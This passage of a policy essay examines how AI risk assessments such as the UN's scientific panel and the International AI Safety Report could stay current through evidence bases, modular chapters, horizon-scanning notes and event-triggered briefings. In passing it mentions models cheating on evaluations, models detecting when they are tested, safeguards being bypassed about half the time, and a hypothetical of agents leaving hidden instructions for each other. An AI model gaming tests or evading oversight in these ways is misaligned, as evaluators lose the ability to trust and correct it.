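METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, comes closest to a proper change log. It lists each addition and correction by date, links to the code and raw data, and shows the older series beside the current one. METR says it doesn't promise to cover every notable model, and Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among those without a published horizon. An evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks because the researchers have to fix broken runs and check whether the model cheated. In early September 2026, the latest log entry was still from 8 May.

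### Collecting evidence and judging it

MIT and the OECD's monitor mainly collect evidence. Concordia AI, the AI Security Institute and METR also interpret evidence, but mostly their own measurements. None of the six weighs the evidence from all sources on a claim and grades the result, as an assessment would.

There are good reasons to have different people collect evidence and judge it. A clerk or a program can collect evidence every day under a published rule, for instance "include every study that tests a named model on at least 50 tasks". Judging requires experts, who disagree and have other jobs. Separating the tasks also makes bias easier to detect, because an expert who can't choose which studies enter the record must explain why she discounts an inconvenient one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, separates evidence collection from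 grading and has an independent review panel. The OECD also analysed the monitor's data separately, in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*. The study sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks which themes are gaining or losing share of coverage. These are trends in media coverage, which may differ from trends in the incidents themselves.

Collecting evidence can't be completely separated from assessing it. The OECD had to define an incident before it could count any, and Concordia AI treats a model's score on a test of honesty as an early warning of loss of control, a choice other experts might dispute. A collector's choices should therefore be open to the same scrutiny as an assessor's.

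Deciding who does each job becomes political when governments are involved. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University describes four arrangements the UN already uses for other risks.

| Who collects | Who analyses | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, for the world as a whole | UN | Climate reports, disaster risk | Misses national circumstances |
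| UN, country by country | UN | Famine warnings | Expensive and hard to coordinate |
| Each country | Each country, then the UN combines the results | Epidemics, aviation, nuclear safety | Uneven quality, late reports |
| UN | Each country | World Bank data portals | No shared judgement |

When the UN both collects and analyses data for the whole world, it can apply the same standards everywhere. The climate reports are an imperfect example, since the IPCC assesses research that others have published. Assessing each country separately allows comparison and can trigger action. In the famine system, for example, the UN can intervene once food insecurity in a country passes a set level. National reporting costs the UN less and draws on local knowledge, but countries may apply the method differently, which makes their results hard to combine. If the UN only supplies data, governments can analyse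 it as they like and may reach conflicting conclusions.

Fournier-Tombs expected the Panel to start with global risks and suggested that it add national assessments later. She thought the Panel would need these to find out whether regulations work, because countries differ in how much AI they use and how much risk they accept. She proposed that an observatory, such as those of the OECD or UNESCO, could collect comparable national data to inform the Panel and publish them.

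This seems right for some claims and unnecessary for others. An AI model's ability to write an exploit hardly depends on the country, so one global record is enough. Effects on jobs vary between countries, as the American and Danish findings showed, and a global record would hide the difference. National self-reporting would probably work worst in the countries assessors know least about, because a government without a national AI strategy is unlikely to have staff who can fill in a risk assessment each year. An observatory that gathers the data itself would avoid this problem, but it would need funding.

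Fournier-Tombs also wanted the measures to remain comparable from year to year, so that governments can tell whether risks are rising or falling. This is difficult because the organisations that produce the data keep improving their methods.

### When old figures change

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that had affected its published time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which appeared on 20 March, explains what went wrong. METR gives each model a set of tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve predicts the chance *p* that the model will complete a task that takes a person time *t*:

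$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and *β* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's software was supposed to find the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the results, but it also penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

A small change in steepness can move the horizon a long way when a model succeeds at most of the tasks in the set. Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and there are few longer tasks to test it on. The curve falls to 50% at eight hours if *β* is 2, but at sixteen if *β* is 1. This difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, since the data are the same. The real error was much smaller but worked in the same way. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect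 on those of earlier models.

The correction changes little for the claim in the example record. If the latest horizon alone had fallen by the full 20%, the doubling time since 2024 would have gone from 89 days to roughly 93. But an official who relied on the horizon itself would have to account for the whole reduction. An evidence base should therefore link each number to all the records that use it, so that maintainers can judge the effect on each claim separately.

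METR's other checks show how much a horizon estimate can depend on reasonable choices. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at almost 12 hours, but at just over 7 hours when it excluded publicly available tasks. Fitting other plausible curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. METR also estimated that noise in the human completion times might inflate the best models' horizons by a large amount or not at all, since the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates. The published uncertainty ranges often extend from half to double the estimate, so they include most of these alternatives, including the March correction. A maintainer who recorded only "12 hours" would leave out this uncertainty.

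Epoch AI faced a different difficulty with FrontierMath, its mathematics test, when its June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. METR could recalculate its old horizons from stored results because its tasks had stayed the same. If the wording of a mathematics problem changes, the old answers can't be reused, and someone must run the old models again, if they are still available. If the models are not rerun, the scores from before and after the revision belong in separate series. The OECD is dealing with a similar break in its monitor. It changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older events with the new one.

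Each number in the evidence base needs its retrieval date and the version of the method that produced it. When a number is updated, the old value should stay visible next to the new one, with a note in the log on whether the quantity itself changed or only the way it was measured.

### Testing the same question repeatedly

Frequent updating also produces false alarms, a problem well known in medical statistics. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Suppose an AI tutor has no effect on exam marks. A maintainer who combines all the studies so far and tests them once has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If she tests again whenever a new batch of students arrives, each test is another chance to be wrong, and one mistake is enough to put a false claim in the record. With five tests at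 equal intervals, the chance of at least one false result is about 14%.

Five independent studies, each tested at the 5% level, would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one false positive. The chance is lower when the data accumulate, because each test includes all the earlier data. The correlation between the results after *j* and *k* batches is √(*j*/*k*), so the fourth and fifth results are highly correlated (0.89) and the first and fifth less so (0.45). But the risk grows with every test, and someone who went on testing forever would eventually find a significant effect that doesn't exist.

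Reviewers who continually update medical reviews can borrow remedies for repeated testing from clinical trials, where doctors often look at the results before the trial ends. The simplest is to use a stricter significance threshold. With five planned tests, a threshold of about 1.6% for each keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. But reviewers must know the number of tests in advance, which is difficult when a review has no end date. Under trial sequential analysis, they estimate how many patients it would take to settle the question, then require very strong evidence while the total is far below that number and relax the threshold as it gets closer. They can also avoid repeated significance tests by reporting the size of the effect with its range of uncertainty, and changing their conclusion only if the estimate crosses a threshold they set in advance.

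The last approach probably suits AI best. Trial sequential analysis works when many studies test the same treatment, but an AI tutor tested this year may run on a different model from one tested last year. Before seeing the next study's results, a maintainer can still record what would change her mind, such as "raise confidence if a second group finds a doubling time under five months".

AI trackers have a related problem that no significance threshold will solve. Concordia AI's indices and the AI Security Institute's charts both follow the best or worst result so far, so they can only move in one direction. If ten models have equal ability and the typical measurement error is 5 points, the highest score will on average be nearly 8 points above the truth, and testing more models will push it higher. An evidence base that reports record results should retest each record-holder with fresh runs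 before it changes a claim, and show the typical model next to the extreme one.

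## Chapters and working groups on different schedules

A chapter is harder to update on its own than a record in an evidence base, because the same writers and reviewers usually work on all the chapters at once. A body that wants to publish some chapters more often than others can give each subject its own group of experts, leave some subjects to another institution, or keep its experts together and have them write several kinds of document on different schedules.

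### A working group for each subject

In April 2025, while UN member states were still negotiating the Panel's terms, Morse and colleagues proposed giving it four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each. Each group would have a chair from a central committee of independent experts and a vice-chair from an organisation already working in the field.

| Working group | What it would cover | Possible partner |
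|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and risks | What advanced AI can do, misuse, malfunctions, loss of control | UK AI Security Institute |
| Impacts | Jobs, the wider economy, climate, privacy | UNESCO |
| Accessibility | Adoption, training, help for countries with little expertise | UN Development Programme |
| Sustainable development | Uses such as vaccine development and irrigation | International Telecommunication Union |

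The experts would serve two-year terms alongside their normal jobs. Morse and colleagues expected the workload to make some of them leave early, so they wanted partner organisations that would retain knowledge of how the last report was produced. They suggested the AI Security Institute partly because it had helped to produce the first Report. Choosing it would also make it easier to combine the two efforts, if desired.

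Each of the four groups would meet about every two weeks and publish a report, then an update six months later, for a total of eight documents a year. The central committee would start drafting the annual report when the groups' four reports came out, add new findings from the updates, and publish in time for the Global Dialogue. A group could also write an ad hoc report on an urgent topic in less than six months, and its chair would make the final decision on which topics to take up.

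Each group would release a preliminary draft as soon as its members approved it, and a final version after consulting the central committee. Readers would get the findings before the consultation, which is the slowest part of the process. But journalists rarely wait for a final version, so the group would have to be ready to defend its draft.

The schedule would be tight. If the groups published reports in October 2026 and updates in April 2027, ahead of the Global Dialogue that May, the committee would have six months to combine the reports but only about four weeks to add the updates, which contain the newest evidence. A council of 40 governments would then review the text and could amend it by a two-thirds vote. The groups could publish their updates earlier, but the annual report would then use older evidence.

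The plan divides the work by subject but puts every group on the same schedule. The group on sustainable development would report as often as the group on capabilities, although the evidence on sustainable development probably changes more slowly. Morse and colleagues valued the groups mainly because specialists work more efficiently and because a wide range of subjects would interest more countries. Only the ad hoc reports would allow faster reporting on a fast-changing subject.

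It would also need 60 to 80 people for the four groups, in addition to the 15 to 20 on the committee. Morse and colleagues doubted that a committee of this size could staff the groups, write their reports and produce the annual report in a single year. The Panel is not much better placed, with 40 members for seven working groups, or fewer than six each unless some people sit on several. If every group reported twice a year, those 40 people would have to produce 14 documents a year on top of the annual report.

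### Two institutions

Eight months earlier, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) had argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single organisation could produce everything governments want from an assessment. Including more countries makes an assessment more legitimate but slower. Covering more subjects wins broader support but gives members more to disagree about. Writers who insist on peer-reviewed research miss the newest information, much of which AI companies keep to themselves. The paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School.

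One proposal is to have two processes. The UN would run a broad one modelled on the IPCC, in which scientists and governments write the report together over several years. Independent academics would run a narrow one on the risks of advanced AI. They would publish at least once a year and have full control of the text, while governments might only endorse the list of questions.

Such a process is slow, since 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Pouget and colleagues accepted this because they thought the negotiation was useful in itself. Officials who negotiate the text develop a shared understanding, which they bring to other talks on AI. But research on advanced AI moves too fast for such a process, and politicians could easily distort a discussion of uncertain future risks.

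The two teams would need to cooperate without depending on each other. The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input to its own, and the teams could share advisers or staff. Pouget and colleagues warned against going much further. If the independent team had to wait for a stage in the UN process, it would lose its speed, and pressure to harmonise the findings could weaken its independence. The UN team shouldn't rely on the independent report alone, since some member states might feel excluded and reject the result.

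The UN set up its Panel differently. Member states gave it a broad subject but also a yearly deadline, and governments do not approve its reports. The Panel is closer to the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, whose scientists the General Assembly appoints and whose reports governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues thought the committee's model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

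The Panel and the Report therefore cover different ground, with some overlap, at the same pace. In 2026 their full assessments came out five months apart. If the 2027 assessments come out on the expected dates, they will be three months apart, and readers may then wait nine months for the next full assessment. An autumn update to the Report, like those of 2025, would break up that wait.

Bengio's role in both bodies makes them easy to coordinate and is a closer link than shared advisers or staff. When both reach the same conclusion about a frontier risk, a government should probably treat this as less than two independent opinions.

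### Several documents from the same experts

The Panel has chosen to keep its experts together and vary what they write. The idea of such a panel comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's 2024 final report. That body worked by majority consensus and did not expect every member to endorse every point. The Panel could use a similar rule for its briefs, which would then take less negotiation than an annual report that all 40 members must accept.

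In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that the text would be "updated progressively throughout the year" and that briefs would deal with developments as they arose. A brief doesn't change the report, so unless the Panel also revises the July text, anyone who reads only the report won't learn about the Hugging Face breach. A progressive update would correct the report itself, though it might attract less attention than a separate brief.

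The main weakness is that every document draws on the same 40 people. A yearly report on seven areas needs most of them in the months before the deadline, so they will find it easiest to write briefs in the summer and autumn, but important evidence may well arrive at other times, such as March.

### What the two key updates involved

The two key updates to the Report are the closest thing so far to a trial of separate chapters. The first, which the UK government published in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological weapons, cyberattacks, jobs and human oversight of AI. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out that November and covered safeguards and risk management. It reported, for example, that attackers given ten attempts could still get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time, and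 that models whose weights anyone can download were less than a year behind the best closed ones. It left one subject, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, for the 2026 edition.

Each of the two updates has about a tenth as much text as the 2026 edition. That edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The writing teams changed with the subject. Sixteen people wrote the first update and eleven wrote the second, both led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Nine people worked on both. The seven who worked only on the first included specialists in jobs, persuasion and biological risk, and two new writers joined for the second. A modular assessment would probably work the same way, with a small core team keeping the chapters in one style and specialists joining for their own subjects.

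Review was similar in form to that of a full edition, but lighter. The same 23 senior advisers served for both updates, and government nominees gave technical feedback on both. The acknowledgements name five outside specialists in the first update and three in the second. The 2026 edition lists about 70 informal reviewers, 18 companies and some 30 civil society organisations. A few outside organisations also contributed to the updates, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) names four from Australia.

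Much of the material then reappeared in the full edition. The 2026 edition opens with seven developments since January 2025, and at least four of them were already in the updates:

- gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- gains from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training
- extra safeguards against biological misuse
- the growing number of companies with published safety frameworks

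Everyone on the two writing teams also worked on the edition. Apart from two planning advisers, the seven people who had written both updates were the edition's chapter leads and core writers.

The October figure of more than two hours was for tasks that AI systems complete half the time. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour. The two statements are compatible, because the tasks AI systems can complete reliably are shorter than those they complete half the time, but an official comparing the two documents might conclude that AI had got worse.

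The updates are limited evidence of how much work frequent publication takes. The second came out about a week before the evidence cutoff for the 2026 edition. The writers were presumably drafting the edition at the same time, so they may have done little extra work for the updates beyond publishing parts of it early. An update in May, with no edition under way, would probably take more work. Bengio said in AAP's press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) that the aim was to provide timely updates "in advance of" the second edition. The Australian department's page, last changed in June 2026, still listed only two updates.

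### How often a chapter should appear

A simple calculation shows how a team could set a schedule for each chapter. Let *c* be the cost of one update and *r* the number of findings that go out of date in a year. Let *v* be the yearly cost of leaving one outdated finding in the text. A team that updates every *T* years makes 1/*T* updates a year, at a cost of *c*/*T*. Immediately after an update no findings are out of date, and immediately before the next one *rT* are. On average the chapter contains *rT*/2 outdated findings, which cost *rvT*/2 a year. The total is

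$$\text{yearly cost} = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{rvT}{2}$$

If the team waits longer between updates, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rv}}$$

In an illustrative case, an update takes three months of staff time, and an outdated finding does as much harm in a year as the loss of six months of staff time. Each year, four findings go out of date in a chapter on AI agents and one in a chapter on jobs. The best interval between updates is then six months for the agents chapter and a year for the jobs chapter.

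| Schedule | Agents: cost per year | Jobs: cost per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chapters once a year | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Both chapters every 7.6 months, the best shared interval | 12.3 | 6.6 | 19 |
| Agents every 6 months, jobs every year | 12 | 6 | 18 |

Evidence about agents changes four times as fast, but the team should update that chapter only twice as often, because the best update frequency rises with the square root of the rate of change. The exact interval matters little, since waiting twice or half as long as is best incurs a loss only 25% above the minimum.

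Separate schedules save less here than I expected. Moving both chapters from a yearly schedule to the best shared one saves two months of staff time a year, and giving each chapter its own schedule saves only one more month. Separate schedules save more when the chapters differ more. If sixteen findings about agents went out of date every year, separate schedules would take about 14% less staff time than the best shared one.

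Each release also takes staff time that doesn't depend on the number of chapters in it, such as time spent organising reviewers and announcing the result. Suppose the jobs chapter comes out with every second update of the agents chapter, and revising one chapter takes three months of staff time. If the fixed work for each release takes more than three months of staff time, publishing both chapters together every time takes less staff time overall.

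A team can estimate *r* fairly easily by counting how many findings changed between past editions. Estimating *v* is harder because *v* depends on what readers do with a finding. The best scores on mathematics tests change quickly, but few governments act on them, so a chapter about them may not need updating more often than a chapter whose findings change slowly but that ministers use every week.

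A team with a standing evidence base could also do without fixed dates, because it would know how many findings were out of date. In the example, it would do best to update the agents chapter when two findings had changed and the jobs chapter when one had. If the team could revise immediately, the yearly total would fall from 12 to 9 months for agents and from 6 to 3 for jobs, because it would never update a chapter in which nothing had changed. But reviewers with other work need to know dates in advance, which is a good reason to keep a schedule.

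### When something changes too fast

Search engines have a similar problem keeping their copies of web pages up to date. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina studied how a program that can fetch only a fixed number of pages a day should divide its visits. Their well-known finding, that it should sometimes ignore the pages that change most often, seems to contradict the formula.

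In the simplest example, one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the program can fetch only one of them. Fetching the fast page gives an expected gain of only 40 minutes (1/36 of a day) with a correct copy, because the page will soon change again, compared with six hours (a quarter of a day) for the slow page.

They then considered five pages that change between one and five times a day, with five fetches a day to share among them. The best way to divide the fetches depends on how one measures the harm of an outdated copy. The first two rows of results are theirs, and the third applies the cost formula to the same pages.

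| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches if a copy is simply right or wrong | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Fetches if harm grows with the time a copy has been wrong | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Fetches if harm grows with the number of missed changes | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.33 |

The fixed budget is the same in all three rows, so the difference comes from whether a copy that has missed five changes is worse than one that has missed a single change. If it is worse, the harm keeps growing until the next visit, so the fastest-changing pages should get the most visits. Otherwise, a fast-changing page is soon as wrong as it can be, and a visit achieves little.

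Some findings about AI become wrong all at once, while others become less accurate over time. A statement about which model leads a test may be wrong within weeks, so a quarterly chapter would name the wrong model for most of the quarter. The writers should leave out the name and refer readers to a tracker. Frequent updates are justified for figures such as the length of task that AI systems can complete, because an official who relies on an old figure makes a bigger mistake every month.

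A tracker can follow fast-changing facts because each update takes so little work. If a program reduced the work per update to a hundredth, the best interval between updates would shrink to a tenth, so for agents it would fall from half a year to about 18 days. Experts could then spend their time on the conclusions, which a program can't revise.

### Chapters that depend on one another

Both calculations treat each chapter as independent, but much of an assessment's analysis of risks depends on its findings about capabilities, and its discussion of safeguards depends on both. The second key update, for example, cited the first update's findings on capabilities to explain the need for stronger safeguards. It could do so because the first update had come out six weeks earlier.

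A chapter can therefore go out of date even when nobody has published anything new on its own subject. For example, one finding is that downloadable models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If closed models suddenly improved and the gap grew to two years, governments would have more time to prepare before anyone could download a model with the same abilities and remove its safeguards. The writers of the chapter on downloadable models would have to revise it because of a change in closed models, which another chapter covers.

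Suppose new research on jobs makes one finding in the jobs chapter obsolete each year, and one of the four yearly changes in the agents chapter makes another obsolete. The jobs chapter then loses two findings a year, and its best update interval falls from a year to about eight and a half months. A team that tracked only research on jobs would therefore update the chapter too rarely.

The order of publication matters too. Under the plan by Morse and colleagues, the four groups would report at the same time, so the impacts group could cite only the capabilities report from six months before. The group chairs could share drafts at the central committee's monthly meetings, but the drafts could still change. If the impacts group published two months after the capabilities group, it could use a finished report only two months old. The Report and the Panel may publish in a similar order in 2027,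 with the narrow assessment of frontier risks coming out a few months before the broad one.

Pouget and colleagues describe a more flexible arrangement in the UN-linked body on biodiversity, which forms working groups when it needs them and dissolves them afterwards. They report that this flexibility reduced consistency and policy relevance. Groups that exist for one report have little reason to track later changes to the findings they borrowed. A chapter with a permanent maintainer could list the findings it takes from other chapters, with the version of each, so that anyone who changes one knows whom to tell.

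## Horizon-scanning notes

A horizon-scanning note is a short notice of an early sign, such as a strange test result or one company's report, that may turn out to matter a great deal. Such signs don't belong in a chapter, however often writers update it, because they can include only what the evidence already supports. In a note, the writers report the sign, explain why it would matter if it proved real, and state what evidence would settle the question, without claiming that it is real or even likely to be.

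### Findings, forecasts and scenarios

A finding is a judgement of what the evidence shows, and its authors can grade their confidence in it, as in a claim record. A forecast gives a probability and a date. The 2026 edition of the Report, by Bengio and colleagues, cites a survey in which experts gave AI models a 50% chance of solving 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. The Panel's figure of 88% for 2026 suggests that models passed the level forecast for 2030 about four years early, although the two sets of problems may not match exactly.

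A forecaster also has to define the event precisely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The forecast event has already happened if that suspension counts as restricting an initial public release.

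A scenario describes one way events could go, with no probability attached. The OECD developed four scenarios for AI in 2030, which Bengio and colleagues included in the 2026 edition.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
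| Progress slows | Useful assistants that still can't learn new skills well | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computing power on chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

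Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement among experts on which is most likely. Officials can ask whether a planned law would still make sense in each one, though they can't check a scenario as they would a forecast. Horizon-scanning notes could then help them work out which scenario is happening. For example, if a developer reported that AI systems had done most of the research behind its newest model, that would be an early sign of the fourth.

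Trend lines can miss abilities that appear suddenly. Models got much better at adding large numbers, for example, once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable these jumps are.

### A scan step by step

Conservation scientists have scanned for new threats and opportunities every year since 2009. They use a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts score a list independently, discuss it and score it again. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the latest round in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*.

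1. Each of the 26 participants submitted two to five little-known issues that might affect conservation within five to ten years. They drew on their own research and consulted about 700 people. This produced 96 submissions.
2. The organisers removed six issues about current changes in funding, which they considered outside the scan's scope, and merged duplicates. That left 88.
3. Every participant scored all 88 confidentially, from 1 to 1,000, for novelty and potential impact. Because people tire as they score, the organisers gave out the list in three different orders. They then converted the scores to ranks.
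4. The 35 issues that survived went to a workshop in September 2025. Each participant had looked into four or five of them beforehand, none of them their own.
5. Participants scored each issue again after discussing it, and the organisers published the 15 with the highest median ranks.

Sutherland told the Marist Circle, in *Researchers Identify Top Biological Conservation Issues of 2024*, that the anonymous scoring is meant to "reduce the influence of single individuals". Using median ranks also limits that influence, because someone who gives a favourite issue 1,000 points and every other issue 1 can barely change an issue's median rank.

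In the second step of an AI scan, organisers would probably have to be strict about novelty, or they would get the same familiar risks every time. The conservation scanners set aside three issues because more than 55% of participants had heard of them, though participants could argue for keeping an issue. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* instead surveyed known risks. Its 272 experts rated 24 risk domains and judged that 18 of them carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A government can use these ratings to set priorities, but rating a fixed list is a poor way to find new risk domains.

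The organisers also prefer specific issues. According to the Applied Ecologists Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), issues like "invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic" work, while vague questions are hard to respond to. By the same standard, "AI agents may cooperate in harmful ways" is too vague for a note, but "agents from two developers have started leaving each other hidden instructions in shared code" is specific enough.

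The scan's annual budget was only £9,000 in 2019, though that can hardly have covered the experts' time. An annual scan is also slow for AI, and the list appeared online in December, more than two months after the workshop. An AI body could score signals online every quarter and hold a short call about the top ten. AI tools might help to collect signals, but they haven't yet proved good at choosing them. Three AI models generated 20 topics for the 2024 conservation scan, but none of those topics reached the final list.

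### How earlier scans turned out

In *Ten Years On*, the organisers of the first conservation scan reviewed its 15 topics a decade later, using scientific literature and news coverage. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

Eleven out of 15 is a good record, but with so few topics, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine tenths. The organisers also judged their own work, and because they reviewed only the listed topics, they couldn't tell how many important developments the scanners missed.

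Deciding what counts as a success is harder still. Sutherland and colleagues looked back at six issues from 2016, including artificial superintelligence, which they reported had developed rapidly. But their evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species, process recordings and analyse data, which falls far short of superintelligence. Another issue was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which has not happened because an international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents it for at least 16 years. Counting this as a false alarm would penalise a warning that may have helped prevent the harm, although Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether listing an issue affects what happens to it. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that the purpose of scanning is to improve preparedness, not accuracy,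 which is reasonable, but people won't keep preparing if the issues listed never happen.

### Proposals for the UN Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes itself in its FAQ as an "early-warning system" that helps to distinguish hype from reality. The resolution that created it does not mention such a system, so early warnings would have to take the form of thematic briefs, which the Panel plans to write on "emerging or fast-moving issues", according to its website. The Panel's insistence on broad consensus makes early warning harder, because warnings have to wait until its 40 experts broadly agree that a danger exists.

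Expert surveys are one possible source of signals. The United Nations advisory body that proposed the Panel published the responses to a "Risk Global Pulse Check" as an annex to its final report. The Global Observatory, by the body's former research lead Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, proposes observatories that would be another source.

Data from observatories would show when a known risk is growing, because someone has already decided what to measure. A new kind of risk has no measure yet, so the Panel would need something like the conservation procedure to notice it. An observatory could then start measuring it.

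### A claim that nobody outside can check

Horizon-scanning notes are hardest to write when a company reports that its unreleased model can do something dangerous. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that companies largely design their own models' safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Some models may also detect when they are being tested, so even an honest company could be wrong about its own model.

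Companies set a precedent in 2025 by adding safeguards against biological misuse when their tests "could not rule out" that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This was not a finding that the models could help, though it may be misread as one.

The note below is about an invented case. It treats the company's report as the sign, since one can verify that the company made it, and leaves open whether the capability exists.

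| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Status | Unconfirmed. One source, with a commercial interest. |
| Sign | On 3 March a company reported that an unreleased model had taken control of a simulated electricity grid without human help. Nobody outside the company has examined the model or the test records. |
| Why it would matter | If the model could do this to real grids, people with little expertise might be able to cause blackouts once they had access to it. |
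| What would support it | Outside testers get the same result on a simulation with the defences that grid operators normally use. |
| What would count against it | The simulated grid had no working defences, or staff gave the model hints. |
| Access | The authors asked for the test records on 6 March. The company has not replied. |
| Next review | 3 June, or sooner if outsiders gain access |

The note gives no probability because there is nothing to base one on, and it recommends no action, in keeping with the rules of both the Report and the Panel. The line about access is useful because the company may be exaggerating to impress customers, and a note with the UN's name on it could be valuable publicity. If the company refuses to share its records, readers should know.

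Sometimes a company couldn't cooperate even if it wanted to. Two of the Panel's 40 members are from the United States. An order like the one in June would presumably bar the other 38 from using the model, so the Panel would have to rely on American testers. If those testers confirmed the result, the Panel could then decide whether to issue a full briefing.

### How many notes would be false alarms

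Suppose scanners collect 1,000 signals in a year and 50 of them (5%) mature, meaning that the danger turns out to be real and important. If the scanners flag 80% of those 50, they catch 40 and miss 10. If they also wrongly flag 10% of the other 950, that adds 95 false alarms. Of the 135 signals flagged, 40, or about 30%, mature.

In general, if a share *p* of all signals mature, and the scanners flag a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of flagged signals that are real is

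$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

None of these rates comes from a study of AI signals, so it's worth changing them one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Signals flagged | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| Scanners catch 95% of real signals | 142.5 | 47.5 | 33% |
| Scanners wrongly flag only 5% | 87.5 | 40 | 46% |
| Only 2% of signals mature | 114 | 16 | 14% |
| A second, independent group screens the 135 equally well | 41.5 | 32 | 77% |

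Catching more of the real signals hardly improves the record, because the false alarms come from signals that lead nowhere, which are far more numerous. A second screening helps most, but it loses another eight real signals. The gain would also be smaller in practice, since experts in the same field tend to make the same mistakes. The conservation scan's second round has this weakness, because the same people score both times. The scan's better record may be due partly to experts submitting only issues they already thought promising, and partly to a generous definition of success.

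Flags are still informative when 30% of flagged signals mature. Only ten of the 865 unflagged signals mature, or about 1%, so a flagged signal is about 25 times as likely to mature as an unflagged one.

### Whether an official body could publish them

If seven in ten notes proved to be false alarms, a government that disliked the Panel's work would have many examples to cite against it. Journalists would also report notes marked "unconfirmed" under "UN warns" headlines. Both would damage the credibility of the annual report, because the same people sign it and the notes.

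Supporters of horizon-scanning notes can reply that a clear status label and a public tally of outcomes would make the record acceptable. Labels are easy to design. Fourteen biodiversity professionals plotted the ten issues in *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* by scientific certainty and social agreement, so readers can quickly see which ones are speculative. But labels don't help people who hear about an issue without reading the note.

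The tally seems more valuable, provided its compilers decide in advance what would count as confirmation and include every note. They would also need a category for dangers that people averted, as with Arctic fishing. Even then, one year's tally would be weak evidence, because a body that published 15 notes a year with a 30% success rate would see two or fewer confirmed in about one year in eight by chance.

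Whether 30% is good enough also depends on what readers do with a note. At those odds, a precaution is worth taking if the harm it would prevent is more than about 3.4 times its cost. A ministry that read the note about the electricity grid could reasonably spend a week asking grid operators about their defences, but it would be foolish to pass a law based on that note.

On balance, an official body could publish horizon-scanning notes in a separate series with its own named authors, so that readers don't mistake a false alarm for an error in the annual report. The scanners could first work privately for a year, scoring signals every quarter, sealing their choices and recording what became of each signal. The body could then publish its first notes together with that year's results, including the signals it had missed.

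## Briefings triggered by events

A trigger-based briefing is written after an event and explains what the event means for the people who have to respond, whereas a horizon-scanning note reports something that may turn out to matter. Deciding in advance which events deserve a briefing is the hard part. A body that hasn't done so will have to argue about each event while journalists and governments are already asking for its opinion.

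### Three choices

A trigger has to specify which events count, who declares that one has occurred, and what the body must publish and by when. A promise to "respond to serious incidents" specifies almost none of this. Four kinds of event could count as triggers.

| Event | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An AI agent breaks into an organisation's computers with no human directing it | Outsiders learn of it only if someone discloses it |
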